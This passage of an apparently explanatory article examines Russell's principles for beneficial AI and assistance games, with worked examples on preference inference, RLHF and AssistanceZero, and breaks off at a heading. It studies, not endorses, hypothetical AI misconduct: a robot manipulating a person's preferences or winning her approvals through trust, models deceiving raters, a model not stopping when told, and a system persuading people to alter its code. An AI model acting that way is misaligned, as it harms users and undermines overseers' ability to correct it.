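This could settle the question of the coin toss. Suppose Harriet reconsiders the next day. She would accept with probability 0.6 if her refusal was panic, and 0.1 if she really minds losses. If she accepts, the probability that she panicked rises from 0.5 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86. But a robot that trusted first reactions more than second thoughts could conclude from the same evidence that she had talked herself out of what she really wanted.

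Resource rationality is a fairly plausible normative assumption of the kind the theorem shows is needed, so it doesn't refute the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted a related idea, which explains biases as good shortcuts in the environment where humans evolved. They thought it extremely hard to apply, and objected that it confuses people's goals with evolution's. The version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend doesn't seem to need evolution's goals, but applying it still requires specifying how burdensome people find effort and which shortcuts they can use.

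Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that replacing CIRL's sum of rewards with a utility function over whole futures makes the inference harder. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may prefer apples. But if a utility function can take any form, hers may assign 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. An observer therefore can't learn anything about people's preferences from their behavior without first limiting what they might want.

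Some rule for interpreting people may still be right, but nothing people do could establish which one. This defeats the third principle if "ultimate source" means that behavior is enough by itself. The principle survives on a weaker reading, in which a machine learns everything about a particular person from her behavior but interprets that behavior using assumptions its designers supply. The designers may get those assumptions wrong, much as they may get the objective wrong in the standard model. Still, an assumption such as "people choose worse in a hurry" is far safer to write down than a full account of what people want.

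The poker game also raises a doubt about the word "ultimate". If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read her code. One version would estimate her chances of winning from the cards and call if they were better than even. The other would estimate them from Bob's manner and call if they were worse than even. The engineer could tell her motive from the code, even though both versions behaved the same way. A brain might likewise provide evidence that behavior doesn't, if anyone knew what its parts represented. Russell's earlier word, "best", was more compatible with that possibility.

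### Options that nobody can rank

So far we have assumed that Harriet has definite preferences and that the difficulty is finding them. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that on some important matters, people don't have the kind of preferences an assistance game looks for. The argument comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values are *incommensurable*, meaning they have no common measure. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so it ranks every pair of outcomes. If a person's values leave some pairs unranked, no utility function represents them correctly. An assistance game allows the robot to be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one.

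The lack of a common measure does not by itself imply the lack of a ranking. A judge at a skating competition may have no formula for trading grace against difficult jumps and still be certain who skated best. The argument works only if there are pairs of options in which neither is better and the two are not equally good.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend that stronger claim, and call such cases *preferential gaps*. In their example, a person can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If she were indifferent between the two, an extra $100 for staying would decide the matter. Most people in her position would find the choice just as hard with the $100, which suggests a gap rather than indifference. The paper cites two experimental studies as evidence that real people have such gaps.

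A defender of utility functions can reply that a rational person would have no gaps in her preferences. One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, *completeness*, requires her to be able to rank any two options, and there is a well-known argument that anyone who violates it can lose money. Suppose she plans to stay in her country and has an extra $100. Someone offers to let her trade staying with the $100 for emigrating. She has no preference between the two, so she agrees. He then offers to let her trade emigrating for staying without the $100. She has no preference here either, so she agrees again and ends up staying, as she had planned, but without the $100.

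She can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up staying with the $100, so she now refuses to stay without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit this reply to Elliott Thornley and a general version to Petersen. The reply seems to succeed, and many decision theorists accept that rationality doesn't require completeness. But the rule makes it harder to infer her preferences from her behavior, because whether she takes the second offer depends on what she held before, and a robot that arrives late won't know that.

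Gaps in a person's preferences contradict Russell's definition of a preference, but his first principle could allow for them if it didn't use the word "maximize". When neither of two lives is better than the other, there may be no best life, only several that no other life is better than. A machine could instead follow the weaker rule of never choosing an option when the person prefers another available one. CIRL as defined can't represent these gaps because its reward is a single number.

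### How can a machine serve someone who can't choose?

Benavoli and colleagues keep all three principles in an assistance game for people with incomplete preferences, meaning people who can't rank every pair of options. They model the person as having two or more utility functions, and one option counts as better than another only if it is better on all of them.

Suppose Harriet's present job scores 6 for pay and 3 for interest, and a new job scores 3.1 for pay and 6 for interest. If someone forces her to choose, the weights she gives to pay and to interest vary from day to day around one half. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will see her choices as erratic and estimate that the jobs are worth 4.5 and 4.55 to her. If it is sure of those figures, it will accept the new job for her without asking, for an apparent gain of 0.05. A robot that keeps the two scores separate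 can tell that neither job is better overall, because each scores higher on one measure.

The paper proves that if the person is rational and free to answer that she can't compare two options, nothing the robot could do is better than deferring to her. This only partly restores the off-switch theorem, because deferring may not be better than acting either. For example, accepting the new job for Harriet isn't worse than deferring, since her old job isn't better on both scores. The robot leaves her job unchanged only because the paper adds a rule that it takes no action when its options are incomparable.

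Spizzirri objects that such methods only postpone the problem. When the machine finally acts, it must use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person. Asking about everything would take far too much of people's time, and an answer shows only what somebody chose, not whether the choice was right.

The last point is weaker than it looks. If neither job is better, Harriet's answer doesn't have to reveal which one is, because her choice settles the matter. A robot that leaves the decision to her for this reason defers because it is her life, not because she knows something it doesn't, as in the off-switch game. The three principles don't mention this reason, but they can still take it into account if Harriet wants to make such choices herself, as most people do.

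A more radical criticism is that people make up many of their preferences when someone asks. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a person making a decision first judges the options by separate values such as health or beauty, then weighs these values against each other as far as she can, and finally acts. How she weighs them depends on the context. The people who paid more because of a social security number may have had no settled price in mind until an experimenter asked for one. Similarly, someone's choice between two filmed lives might depend on which film she saw first.

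On such questions, the first principle gives a machine nothing to maximize until somebody asks people what they prefer, and the way they are asked affects their answer. This is much less of a problem for catastrophes, because people will not prefer a famine whatever order the questions come in. The criticism therefore weakens the hope that a machine could choose the best life for each person more than it weakens the hope that a machine could avoid the worst outcomes for everyone.

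### Which year's Harriet?

People's preferences also change. Russell asked in 2022 whether a machine should serve the preferences a person had that year, those she would have in 2035, or some average over time. CIRL avoids the question because θ, which represents the person's preferences, never changes.

Some apparent changes in preference are consistent with a fixed θ. The woman who was still finding out which café she liked had stable tastes that she was learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people who get better information, or who think harder about what they value, can be modeled the same way. A machine could aim at what they would want afterward. Such cases count against CIRL's assumption that the human knows θ, but not against the principles.

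Other changes in what a person wants don't make her wants better informed. She may practice an art in order to come to love it, take up a new way of life, or just drift.

Suppose that at 30 Harriet would value spending her savings on travel at 10 and keeping them at 2. At 60 she will value the travel at 0 and the savings at 10. If the younger Harriet's preferences have weight w and the older Harriet's have weight 1 − w, traveling is worth 10w and saving is worth

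2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w

Traveling scores higher if w is more than 10/18, or about 0.56, but nothing she does at either age reveals what w should be. The first principle doesn't specify how to weight different years of a life, just as it doesn't specify how to weight different people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that adding up the years this way treats a life as a series of separate people and ignores what makes it one person's life.

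Serving only Harriet's present preferences would avoid the sum, but it has odd results. If she is devout and wants never to lose her faith, her machine would have to keep every doubt away from her. Her present preferences may also be the product of bad conditions, since people with few opportunities often learn to want only what they can get.

Russell gives a reason to think that machines cannot avoid influencing people's preferences. Newborn babies don't have the preferences of adults. He suggests that people acquire many of these by something like inverse reinforcement learning, taking on whatever preferences would explain the behavior of those around them. A machine that helps to bring up a child will therefore influence what the child comes to want, whatever the machine does. Russell also finds it hard to explain how people could rationally change their own preferences, because their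 future selves would then be less likely to do what they want now.

The first principle is incomplete because it doesn't specify which year's preferences a machine should serve, but that doesn't make it false. Preferences in Russell's sense are about whole futures, so they can include what sort of person someone wants to become. This gives the machine some guidance whenever the person has a view about that.

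### When the machine does the changing

A machine that serves human preferences could have an incentive to change people, as the social media software with its fixed objective does. Russell warns that it might gradually mold people until they were easier to satisfy, as culture and propaganda already do for those in power.

Suppose Harriet loves opera, which is scarce, and the best life her robot can give her has a value of 6. The robot could turn her into someone who loves game shows, which are on all day, and achieve a value of 60. By her present standards, a life of game shows is worth 3. If the robot counts the satisfaction of whatever she wants at the time, it gains 54 by changing her. If it judges whole futures by what she wants now, it loses 3. The wording of the first principle permits either reading, since it doesn't specify when people have the preferences that the machine should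 realize. Russell's definition in terms of whole futures favors the second reading, which is also much safer.

Even on the safer reading, doubts about how to interpret her can bring the motive back. After the change, Harriet watches game shows with every sign of delight. She may now want to, in which case the robot did her good. Or she may have lost control of her own behavior while her real preferences stayed the same. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations fit everything she does, and that a robot may act on the unlikely one if it promises enough. With a 10 percent chance that she would truly want the new life, changing her is worth

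0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7

which is more than 6. The robot changes her although it is 90 percent sure that this will harm her.

If she is irrational, the robot can gain even without the unlikely explanation, by taking over her behavior and making her pursue her own goals perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot which best served human preferences would take control away from an irrational human, and they admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination. A defender could answer that most people care a great deal about running their own lives, so a life under the robot's control would be worth much less to them. That is a good answer if the robot's prior gives enough weight to this preference.

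Requiring a user's permission protects them less than it seems to. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that must get its user's consent before it does anything important. Users who trust it are easier to assist, so it learns to win their trust, and they then approve actions they would otherwise have refused. The third principle treats these approvals, like other human behavior, as evidence of what the users want. A robot with an accurate model of people would discount them because it would know how it had obtained them. But behavior alone can't provide such a model, and discounting the approvals doesn't help once the users' preferences themselves have changed.

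The challenge, which *Human Compatible* concedes, is serious because a proof that a machine benefits Harriet needs a standard of benefit. If that standard is what she wants, and the machine can change what she wants, the proof can be valid even if the machine leads her to a life she would now find appalling.

To prevent this, designers would need a rule about which influences on people's preferences are acceptable. They could look for it in people's preferences about how their own preferences should change. Spizzirri objects that higher-order preferences conflict in the same way as the values they are supposed to reconcile, and that objection applies here too. A machine could also influence these preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that somebody has to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones and say that it isn't obvious how. Neither the three principles nor people's behavior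 can supply the rule, the latter because a successfully manipulated person behaves like someone who has freely changed her mind.

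## Can a trained system be given the principles as its aim?

The criticisms so far have concerned what objective the first principle should give a machine. Another objection is that nobody knows how to give a chosen objective to a system that learns by training. Engineers can write the goal into the code of a chess program that uses a search procedure, but when they train a large neural network, they choose its data and rewards and have to work with whatever network training produces.

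### What a reward does to a network

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had spent two summers at Russell's research center, reviewed *Human Compatible* on his website. He later added a note to the review rejecting its assumption that reward functions specify goals. "Reward chisels circuits into the AI", he wrote. He thinks a reward often works more like a learning rate, the number that determines how much a training example changes the network.

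The simplest reinforcement learning algorithm shows what he means. Suppose a network with weights w takes action a in situation s, having given it probability π(a | s), and receives a reward r. The algorithm then changes the weights by

Δw = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely and α is the learning rate. Doubling r has exactly the same effect on this step as doubling α. The reward strengthens whatever in the network produced the action. It is usually not even an input to the network, and nothing in the formula makes "get more reward" the network's aim.

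Suppose developers reward an assistant for asking before it deletes files that its user might want to keep. Training could produce a network that aims to protect what the user values, or one that asks whenever a request contains the word "delete". If every training request contains that word, both networks earn the same reward. But if a user writes "clear out the old drafts", only the first network would ask before deleting them. The problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified in inferring people's aims, that the same behavior can fit different aims, therefore applies to machines too. Engineers can at least look inside the network, but to identify its aim they need to know what its parts represent.

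Turner's note implies that choosing a reward is not the same as choosing a goal, but it doesn't imply that trained systems have no goals. What training produces is an open question. In a 2026 post, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compare several ways to think about AI systems: as inflexible computer programs, as alien creatures with learned goals that people can't understand, or as something like digital humans. They point out that the right way to make an assistant useful and aligned with human values depends on which view is correct.

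### Why the principles are affected too

In CIRL, the robot has the same reward as the human by definition. Improving the game can't answer Turner's objection, because Russell's first principle itself requires the machine to have a particular objective and no other. If developers can't give a machine that objective alone, they can't follow Russell's advice as he words it.

The objection also applies to Russell's diagnosis of current AI. In the standard model, people specify an objective and the machine optimizes it. But a trained network may have learned a different objective, so it could be dangerous even if its designers specified exactly what they wanted. Russell accepts that language models, which learn by predicting human text, don't fit the standard model. According to *AI Governance Day*, a report from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, he said that people have no hope of writing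 down objectives completely and correctly, but that training language models to imitate humans is even worse. Human text is full of people pursuing their own ends, and a machine that learned to do the same would be like the robot that wants coffee for itself.

The principles could be defended as a guide to choosing the problem a machine is trained to solve. Developers could then reward a network for helping people whose wishes it hasn't been given, without claiming to know what aim the network acquires. This reading makes the principles usable, but it weakens the argument for safety. Theorems about a machine that maximizes human preferences describe how the network should behave if training succeeded, and they don't cover situations in which its habits differ from what the intended aim requires.

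Turner's original review raises a related difficulty. A machine that serves a person's preferences has to identify the person. In CIRL she is one of the two players, but a trained network forms its own concepts, and its designers would have to find the one that refers to her. If they got it slightly wrong, the machine might serve the "preferences" of something that isn't quite a person. Turner thought an agent might be less sensitive to such errors if it took whichever action a human would rate highest after long thought.

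### Training on ratings

The most common way of training language models on human judgments also relies on ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, and usually train it further on examples of good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. From these choices they fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r. A common version assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

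P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

so that a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the model it started as.

RLHF does not quite follow the first principle, because it optimizes predicted ratings rather than the realization of preferences. The two differ when raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, they may prefer a program with a hidden bug to an honest admission that the task is unfinished. *AssistanceZero*, which Russell co-wrote, argues that RLHF therefore gives assistants an incentive to deceive. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the goal itself, so the assistant gets no reward for fooling the person. But developers can calculate that reward only in a simulation where they know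 the goal, since they can't look up what a real user wants.

RLHF makes little use of uncertainty about preferences, the subject of the second principle. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and training treats that score as correct. Suppose, for example, that 60 percent of people who ask for a sorted customer list want it sorted by name and 40 percent by date. Raters give 1 to a list in the order they wanted, 0 to the other order, and 0.3 to a question about which order they want. Sorting by name averages 0.6, so it scores higher than asking, although it gives 40 percent of users the wrong order. If raters judged the whole conversation, asking and then sorting correctly would score 0.9, after subtracting 0.1 for the user's trouble.

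*AssistanceZero* makes this criticism of training on single answers. The criticism doesn't apply to every version of RLHF, since developers can also rate whole conversations or tell raters to reward useful questions. A language model may represent several things a user could mean, because it learned from people with many purposes. But a fixed score for each answer doesn't by itself require the model to use that information.

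RLHF comes closest to the third principle, since people's ratings are a form of behavior. But the ratings usually come from paid annotators rather than the person the model later serves. After release, the model's weights typically stay fixed until its developers train a new version, although the model can still learn within a conversation, for instance that a user wants shorter answers. When told to stop, Robbie updates a probability distribution over reward functions. The model instead responds in whatever way training has made likely, and it may not stop.

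### Helping to build a house

Until recently, a practical objection to using assistance games instead was that researchers could solve only the smallest ones. Earlier studies typically used games with fewer than 20 possible goals, but *AssistanceZero* reports a method that works with more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human and the assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the plan. They work on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding either air or one of nine kinds of block. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each incorrect one. The plans come from a collection of houses that people built, so the assistant can learn what houses tend to look like.

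The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it collects. Most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to avoid building and contributed nothing. With careful tuning, it built 7 percent of the house. The tuning included rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because it gives the assistant a reason to stop the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

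AssistanceZero, the new algorithm, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and the goal of its game, but the assistant knows neither what its human partner will do next nor what she wants. The new network therefore makes two extra predictions, one of her next action and one of the block at each position in the finished house. The search picks an assistant action, samples a human response, and estimates the reward as an average over the predicted goals:

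estimated reward = Σ p(θ | history) × R(state, actions; θ)

The scoring rule makes it unnecessary to add up 10⁴⁰⁰ terms, which no computer could do. Each block earns or loses its point separately, so the assistant needs only a probability for each position. A block with a 70 percent chance of being right is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, and one with a 40 percent chance is worth −0.2. Since the predictions change as the human builds, the search can also account for what the assistant will learn by waiting.

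The assistant also needs a realistic model of the human to train with. The researchers compared eight models, some based on recordings of five people building 18 houses. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people do, and the assistants trained with them were the worst. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning. Working alone, this model finished 75 percent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for real people. The results support the critics who object to treating people as nearly rational, but they also show that researchers can replace that assumption and still use the cooperative game.

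They then compared the assistant with two others. One learned to predict builders' actions and acted when it was confident, much as code-completion software does. The other had further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. Each worked with the simulated human on 1,000 houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
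| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts builders' actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also took part in a study. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with the new assistant and with a human expert. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

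This is good evidence that large assistance games can be solved well enough to help real people, but weaker evidence that solving them works better than current training methods. The imitating assistant learned from only about nine recorded sessions with the expert, while the new one could practice in simulations that scored it against the true plan. The researchers didn't test full RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

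The study also didn't test whether the assistant would defer when it mattered. The participants knew what to build because the researchers had shown them the plan. The scoring rule was correct, every goal was a house made from known blocks, and nobody tried to switch the assistant off. A prior can cover a huge number of goals and still omit an important one, as this one would if somebody wanted a garden.

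One result bears on Turner's objection. During play, the search calculates expected reward from a formula that the programmers wrote, so they did put an objective into that part of the program. But when they removed the search after training and let the network choose moves directly, it did just as well, building 27.3 percent of the house compared with 27.0 percent with the search. The network had learned to act as if it had that objective, without calculating the reward at each move. These results don't show whether it would still do so in a very different game.

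### How well can any algorithm do?

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), again co-authored by Russell, takes a more theoretical approach to solving these games. In its game, a human and an assistant interact over many rounds, and the human's preference may change between rounds. In each round, she acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward. Unlike the robot in CIRL, the assistant sees the reward after each round, so it can learn whether it understood her.

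Both players can use fast learning algorithms that, in the long run, earn the pair at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The guaranteed average shortfall from that level shrinks slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the players start with a shared code. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better percentage for every game unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

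The 63 percent limit comes from the hardest games, so an assistant may do much better at building houses. The positive result requires the human to follow her algorithm too, which real users won't do. It also assumes that her preferences don't depend on earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits when preferences do depend on earlier rounds, as they would if a machine changed what people want.

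### Language models as players

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends assistance games to conversation, with the hidden θ being a description of the user's intention in ordinary language. Its system, REVOIR, prompts a language model, without retraining it, to suggest several intentions that fit the conversation and score how well each fits. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much that answer would improve its response, and asks the question only if the improvement outweighs the trouble of asking.

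Suppose someone asks who won the World Cup, and there is a 70 percent chance that she means the men's tournament. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, answering for the men is worth 0.7 on average. Asking which one she means subtracts 0.05 for the interruption, so it is worth 0.95. But if she can correct a wrong answer with a loss of only 0.1, answering first is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, and the assistant shouldn't ask. It should still ask before taking an action she can't undo, such as sending an email.

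REVOIR reasons this way when users can correct it, asking fewer questions and needing less clarification overall. In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they had more time to reason, so better reasoning alone may not make an assistant act on its uncertainty. However, all the users were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

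Tan Zhi-Xuan, one of the researchers, rejects the first principle as a general aim but accepts reward functions for limited tasks like these. REVOIR partly avoids Turner's objection, because programmers wrote the rule for when to ask. But the language model still supplies the possible intentions and scores them. If its training had given it some other aim, that aim could affect both the intentions it supplies and their scores.

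The alternative is to train the model itself in the game. *AssistanceZero* ends with a sketch of how to do this. One language model plays a user with a written task that the assistant can't see, and another judges whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that fooled the user would still get a low score from the judge. The method works only if the judge is harder to fool than the user and the written task includes what matters. The assistant may be uncertain about the task, but the judge's description of it is fixed, so mistakes in that description cause the same problems as in the standard model.

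*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains language models in much this way, with simulated users who reveal hidden details of what they want when asked. The model has 32 conversations about each task, and a judge scores each conversation. Training strengthens the behavior in a conversation in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average of the 32. If the average is 0.6, for example, a conversation that scores 0.8 counts twice as much as one that scores 0.7. This is the process Turner describes, and it can teach a model to ask useful questions without writing an aim into the model.

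Ratings can also work over whole conversations. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a simulated user rates every turn and the assistant learns to maximize the average rating. Assistants trained on these ratings did better than ones trained on scores from an outside judge. This is evidence that ratings are not always the worse training signal, but an assistant trained this way is still rewarded for pleasing the user, whether or not it has helped.

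All these methods depend on how closely simulated users resemble real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that most researchers simply have a language model play the user, and examines how this affects the assistant's work with real people. The Minecraft results suggest that the effect could be large.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the choices to the programmer, without guessing the programmer's goals. The assistant keeps writing as long as the combined probability of its text stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would write two passages with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, because their combined probability is 0.72, but stop before a third with a probability of 0.6, which would lower the combined probability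 to 0.43. The assistant defers to people without any uncertainty about a reward function, so it is a small counterexample to the idea that deference requires such uncertainty. However, autocompleting code is much easier than the tasks Russell worries about.

### Russell's view in 2026

In January 2026 Russell told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that researchers had developed first answers and a theoretical framework for building AI that provably benefits people. He did not claim that existing systems were built that way, and he said that if companies built machines more powerful than humans, they would have no way to control them.

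In the autumn, OpenAI scrapped a model that it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. Russell said "I think it's about time" in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian report of the same interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what people want cannot be built. He also said that he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. He rejected the view that alignment is a one-time process after which developers can leave a system to work alone.

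The second principle starts from the same premise, that the machine will not know exactly what people want, so this need not mean giving up on the principles. His comments are a stronger objection to training that tries to settle a model's behavior before release and has no way to detect mistakes afterward.

For the systems companies are building now, Russell proposes rules that don't mention objectives. He told Handelsblatt that AI systems should never copy themselves without permission, pretend to be human, or advise terrorists on biological weapons. An inspector could catch a system breaking one of these rules without knowing what aim training had given it. To show that the system would never break one, the inspector would need to know much more about how it would behave in untested situations.

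## What can "provably beneficial" mean?

Nobody has proved that any AI system now in use is beneficial, and Russell does not say that anyone has. In *Human Compatible* he calls "provably beneficial" an "aspiration rather than a promise". The phrase could mean at least four things:

- a theorem about a model, which shows that the robot in a mathematical game benefits the human in that game
- a conditional guarantee about a real machine, which holds if certain assumptions are true and comes with checks on those assumptions
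- a bound, which shows how much of the benefit remains if the assumptions are wrong by a given amount
- an aim for research, to design machines about which people can prove such things

A small example with invented numbers helps to tell them apart. A robot can tidy its owner's study while she is on a long flight and out of reach. Nine owners in ten would be pleased, which is worth 10 to them. The tenth knows where everything is in her piles of paper, and tidying them would set her back 30. Leaving the study alone is worth 0. The robot knows these proportions but not which kind of owner it has, so tidying has an expected value of

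0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6

and the robot tidies. This is a theorem about a model, though a very short one. Whether it shows that the robot is *beneficial* depends on the comparison.

### Beneficial compared with what?

In his 2017 slides, Russell wanted a theorem that the human is "provably better off with the robot" than without it. *Human Compatible* sets a higher standard, the best behavior possible for any machine with the same capabilities. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Russell co-wrote, proposes a third standard, an absolute limit on harm set by society, such as a maximum number of serious accidents a year. The paper cites bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory has since cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

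A machine can meet one of the three standards and fail another. Suppose that having no robot is worth 0, the best possible machine earns 100, and society accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Suppose also that a machine counts as nearly the best if it has at least a 99 percent chance of earning at least 95.

| Machine | Better than no robot, on average? | Nearly the best, with high probability? | Within the limit on harm? |
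|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | No, only as good | No | Yes |
| Earns 40 and never causes a disaster | Yes | No | Yes |
| Earns 99, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000 instead | Yes, averages about 89 | Yes | No |
| Earns 99, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 instead | No, averages about −901 | Yes | No |

As the last row shows, a machine can be nearly the best with high probability and still do terrible damage on average. A theorem that guarantees good results only with "very high probability" therefore also needs a limit on how bad the remaining cases can be. The limit on harm doesn't ensure any benefit by itself, because a machine that does nothing meets it.

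Comparing a robot with no robot is also ambiguous, because "no robot" could mean switching the robot off or never having bought it. Suppose a hospital buys a robot and dismisses its night porters. Switching the robot off now would leave the hospital worse off than if it had never bought one. Keeping the robot on could therefore be better than switching it off and still be worse than never having bought it. The off-switch game doesn't separate the two comparisons, since it gives switching off a value of 0 and doesn't model earlier events such as the dismissals.

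### Is a CIRL robot worth having?

In *If We Succeed*, Russell writes that a robot that solves an assistance game has "nonnegative value to humans", under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. He cites the original CIRL paper for this, but none of that paper's three numbered theorems is about this claim. They concern reducing the game to a single-agent problem, acting on the mean of the posterior, and the human's reason to teach. The proofs are in a supplement, and the paper mentions no further theorem there.

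A proof of Russell's claim is easy to supply. Suppose the robot has a do-nothing action that leaves the world exactly as it would be without the robot. Let V₀(θ) be what a human with reward parameter θ would achieve alone, and V(θ) what she achieves with the robot when both follow the optimal pair of policies. In one of the available pairs, the human behaves as if she were alone and the robot always does nothing. That pair is worth E[V₀(θ)] on average. The optimal pair has the highest average of all, so

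E[V(θ)] ≥ E[V₀(θ)]

and the robot's average value, the difference between the two sides, can't be negative.

The argument depends on a do-nothing action, which CIRL's definition doesn't require. Robbie has no such action in the paperclip game, where he must make at least 90 items. The robot in the navigation experiment has one, but uses it only to wait during the human's turn. A real robot takes up space, and its presence may change how people behave, so it may affect the world even when it stands still.

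The prior also has to be correct. The optimal pair of policies has the highest average reward over the robot's prior, and this is the average over real people only if the prior matches them. If four in ten owners hated having their studies tidied, a robot that expected one in ten to hate it would still tidy, for an average reward of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. Tidying breaks even when a quarter of owners hate it.

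Finally, the argument applies to the optimal pair of policies, not to every equilibrium. Suppose a job is worth 1 if Harriet does it alone and 0.5 if she splits it with Robbie, because handing over wastes time. If only one of them tries to split it, the job fails and is worth 0. Splitting the job is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing policy alone, but Harriet would be better off without a robot.

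Even when all these conditions hold, the result is true only on average. With a correct prior, the tidying robot is worth 6 to the average owner but −30 to one owner in ten. If every owner could veto the tidying without inconvenience by answering a message from the plane, knew what she wanted and never made a mistake, the robot would tidy only for owners who wanted it. Nobody would lose, and the average would rise to 9. This holds for any prior, provided the robot waits for the answer. The assumptions of the off-switch theorem therefore support a stronger guarantee than the averaging argument does, but they require much more of the human.

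### Rigid beams and rational humans

A theorem is only as good as its assumptions. Mathematicians define the objects they study, so their axioms are true by definition, but assumptions about people or machines can be false. *Human Compatible* warns that a proof based on false assumptions is about an imaginary world.

Engineers often work with imaginary worlds. They may begin an analysis by assuming a rigid beam, which is infinitely strong and never bends. No such beam exists, but if the forces they calculate would bend a real steel beam only slightly, the answer is close enough. A good engineer also knows when the assumption will fail, such as when large forces push on both ends of a beam. A slight bend then increases the sideways force, which bends the beam further until it may collapse. The engineer starts again with a flexible beam of a given stiffness. That beam is imaginary too, since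 real ones have tiny flaws that can grow into cracks. The engineer keeps replacing assumptions until the remaining ones seem true enough, and then tests the structure.

Russell says that assuming a rational human is a bit like assuming a rigid beam, but probably much worse, because people are not even close to rational. Engineers can also look up how far steel bends, while nobody has comparable figures for how far people's choices depart from their preferences.

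Some results about assistance games still hold when their assumptions are slightly wrong. In the off-switch game, the value of waiting falls steadily as Harriet makes more mistakes, and with Russell's prior for the hotel, Robbie keeps waiting until her error rate reaches about 31 percent. In the three-state machine of Marklund and colleagues, however, a small error in the reward function was enough to produce the worst possible outcome. A theorist who assumes a rational human needs to know which of these cases a real machine would resemble.

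Russell adds that researchers should be suspicious of proofs that succeed. A proof may work only because its assumptions are unrealistically strong or its definition of safety is too weak. For example, "better off on average" is a weak definition because a robot could satisfy it and still put its owner's papers in alphabetical order when she didn't want that.

A proof can also depend on an assumption that nobody noticed. Programmers can prove that a system encrypts a password before sending it, yet an attacker may recover the password from the sound of the keyboard or the voltage on the power line. These *side-channel attacks* succeed because the proof treats the computer as purely digital, when it is also a physical object. Security researchers have responded with encryption code that produces the same voltage pattern whatever the message. Proofs about AI have a similar gap, because they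 separate the program from the world it acts on. Even if someone proves that a learning system can't overwrite its own code, the system could still learn to persuade a person to change it.

Some proofs don't need the assumption that people have roughly coherent and stable preferences, which is one of those Russell labels "otherwise we might as well go home". For example, a proof that a machine will never make a dangerous pathogen could protect people even if their preferences were neither coherent nor stable.

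### What would the theorem look like?

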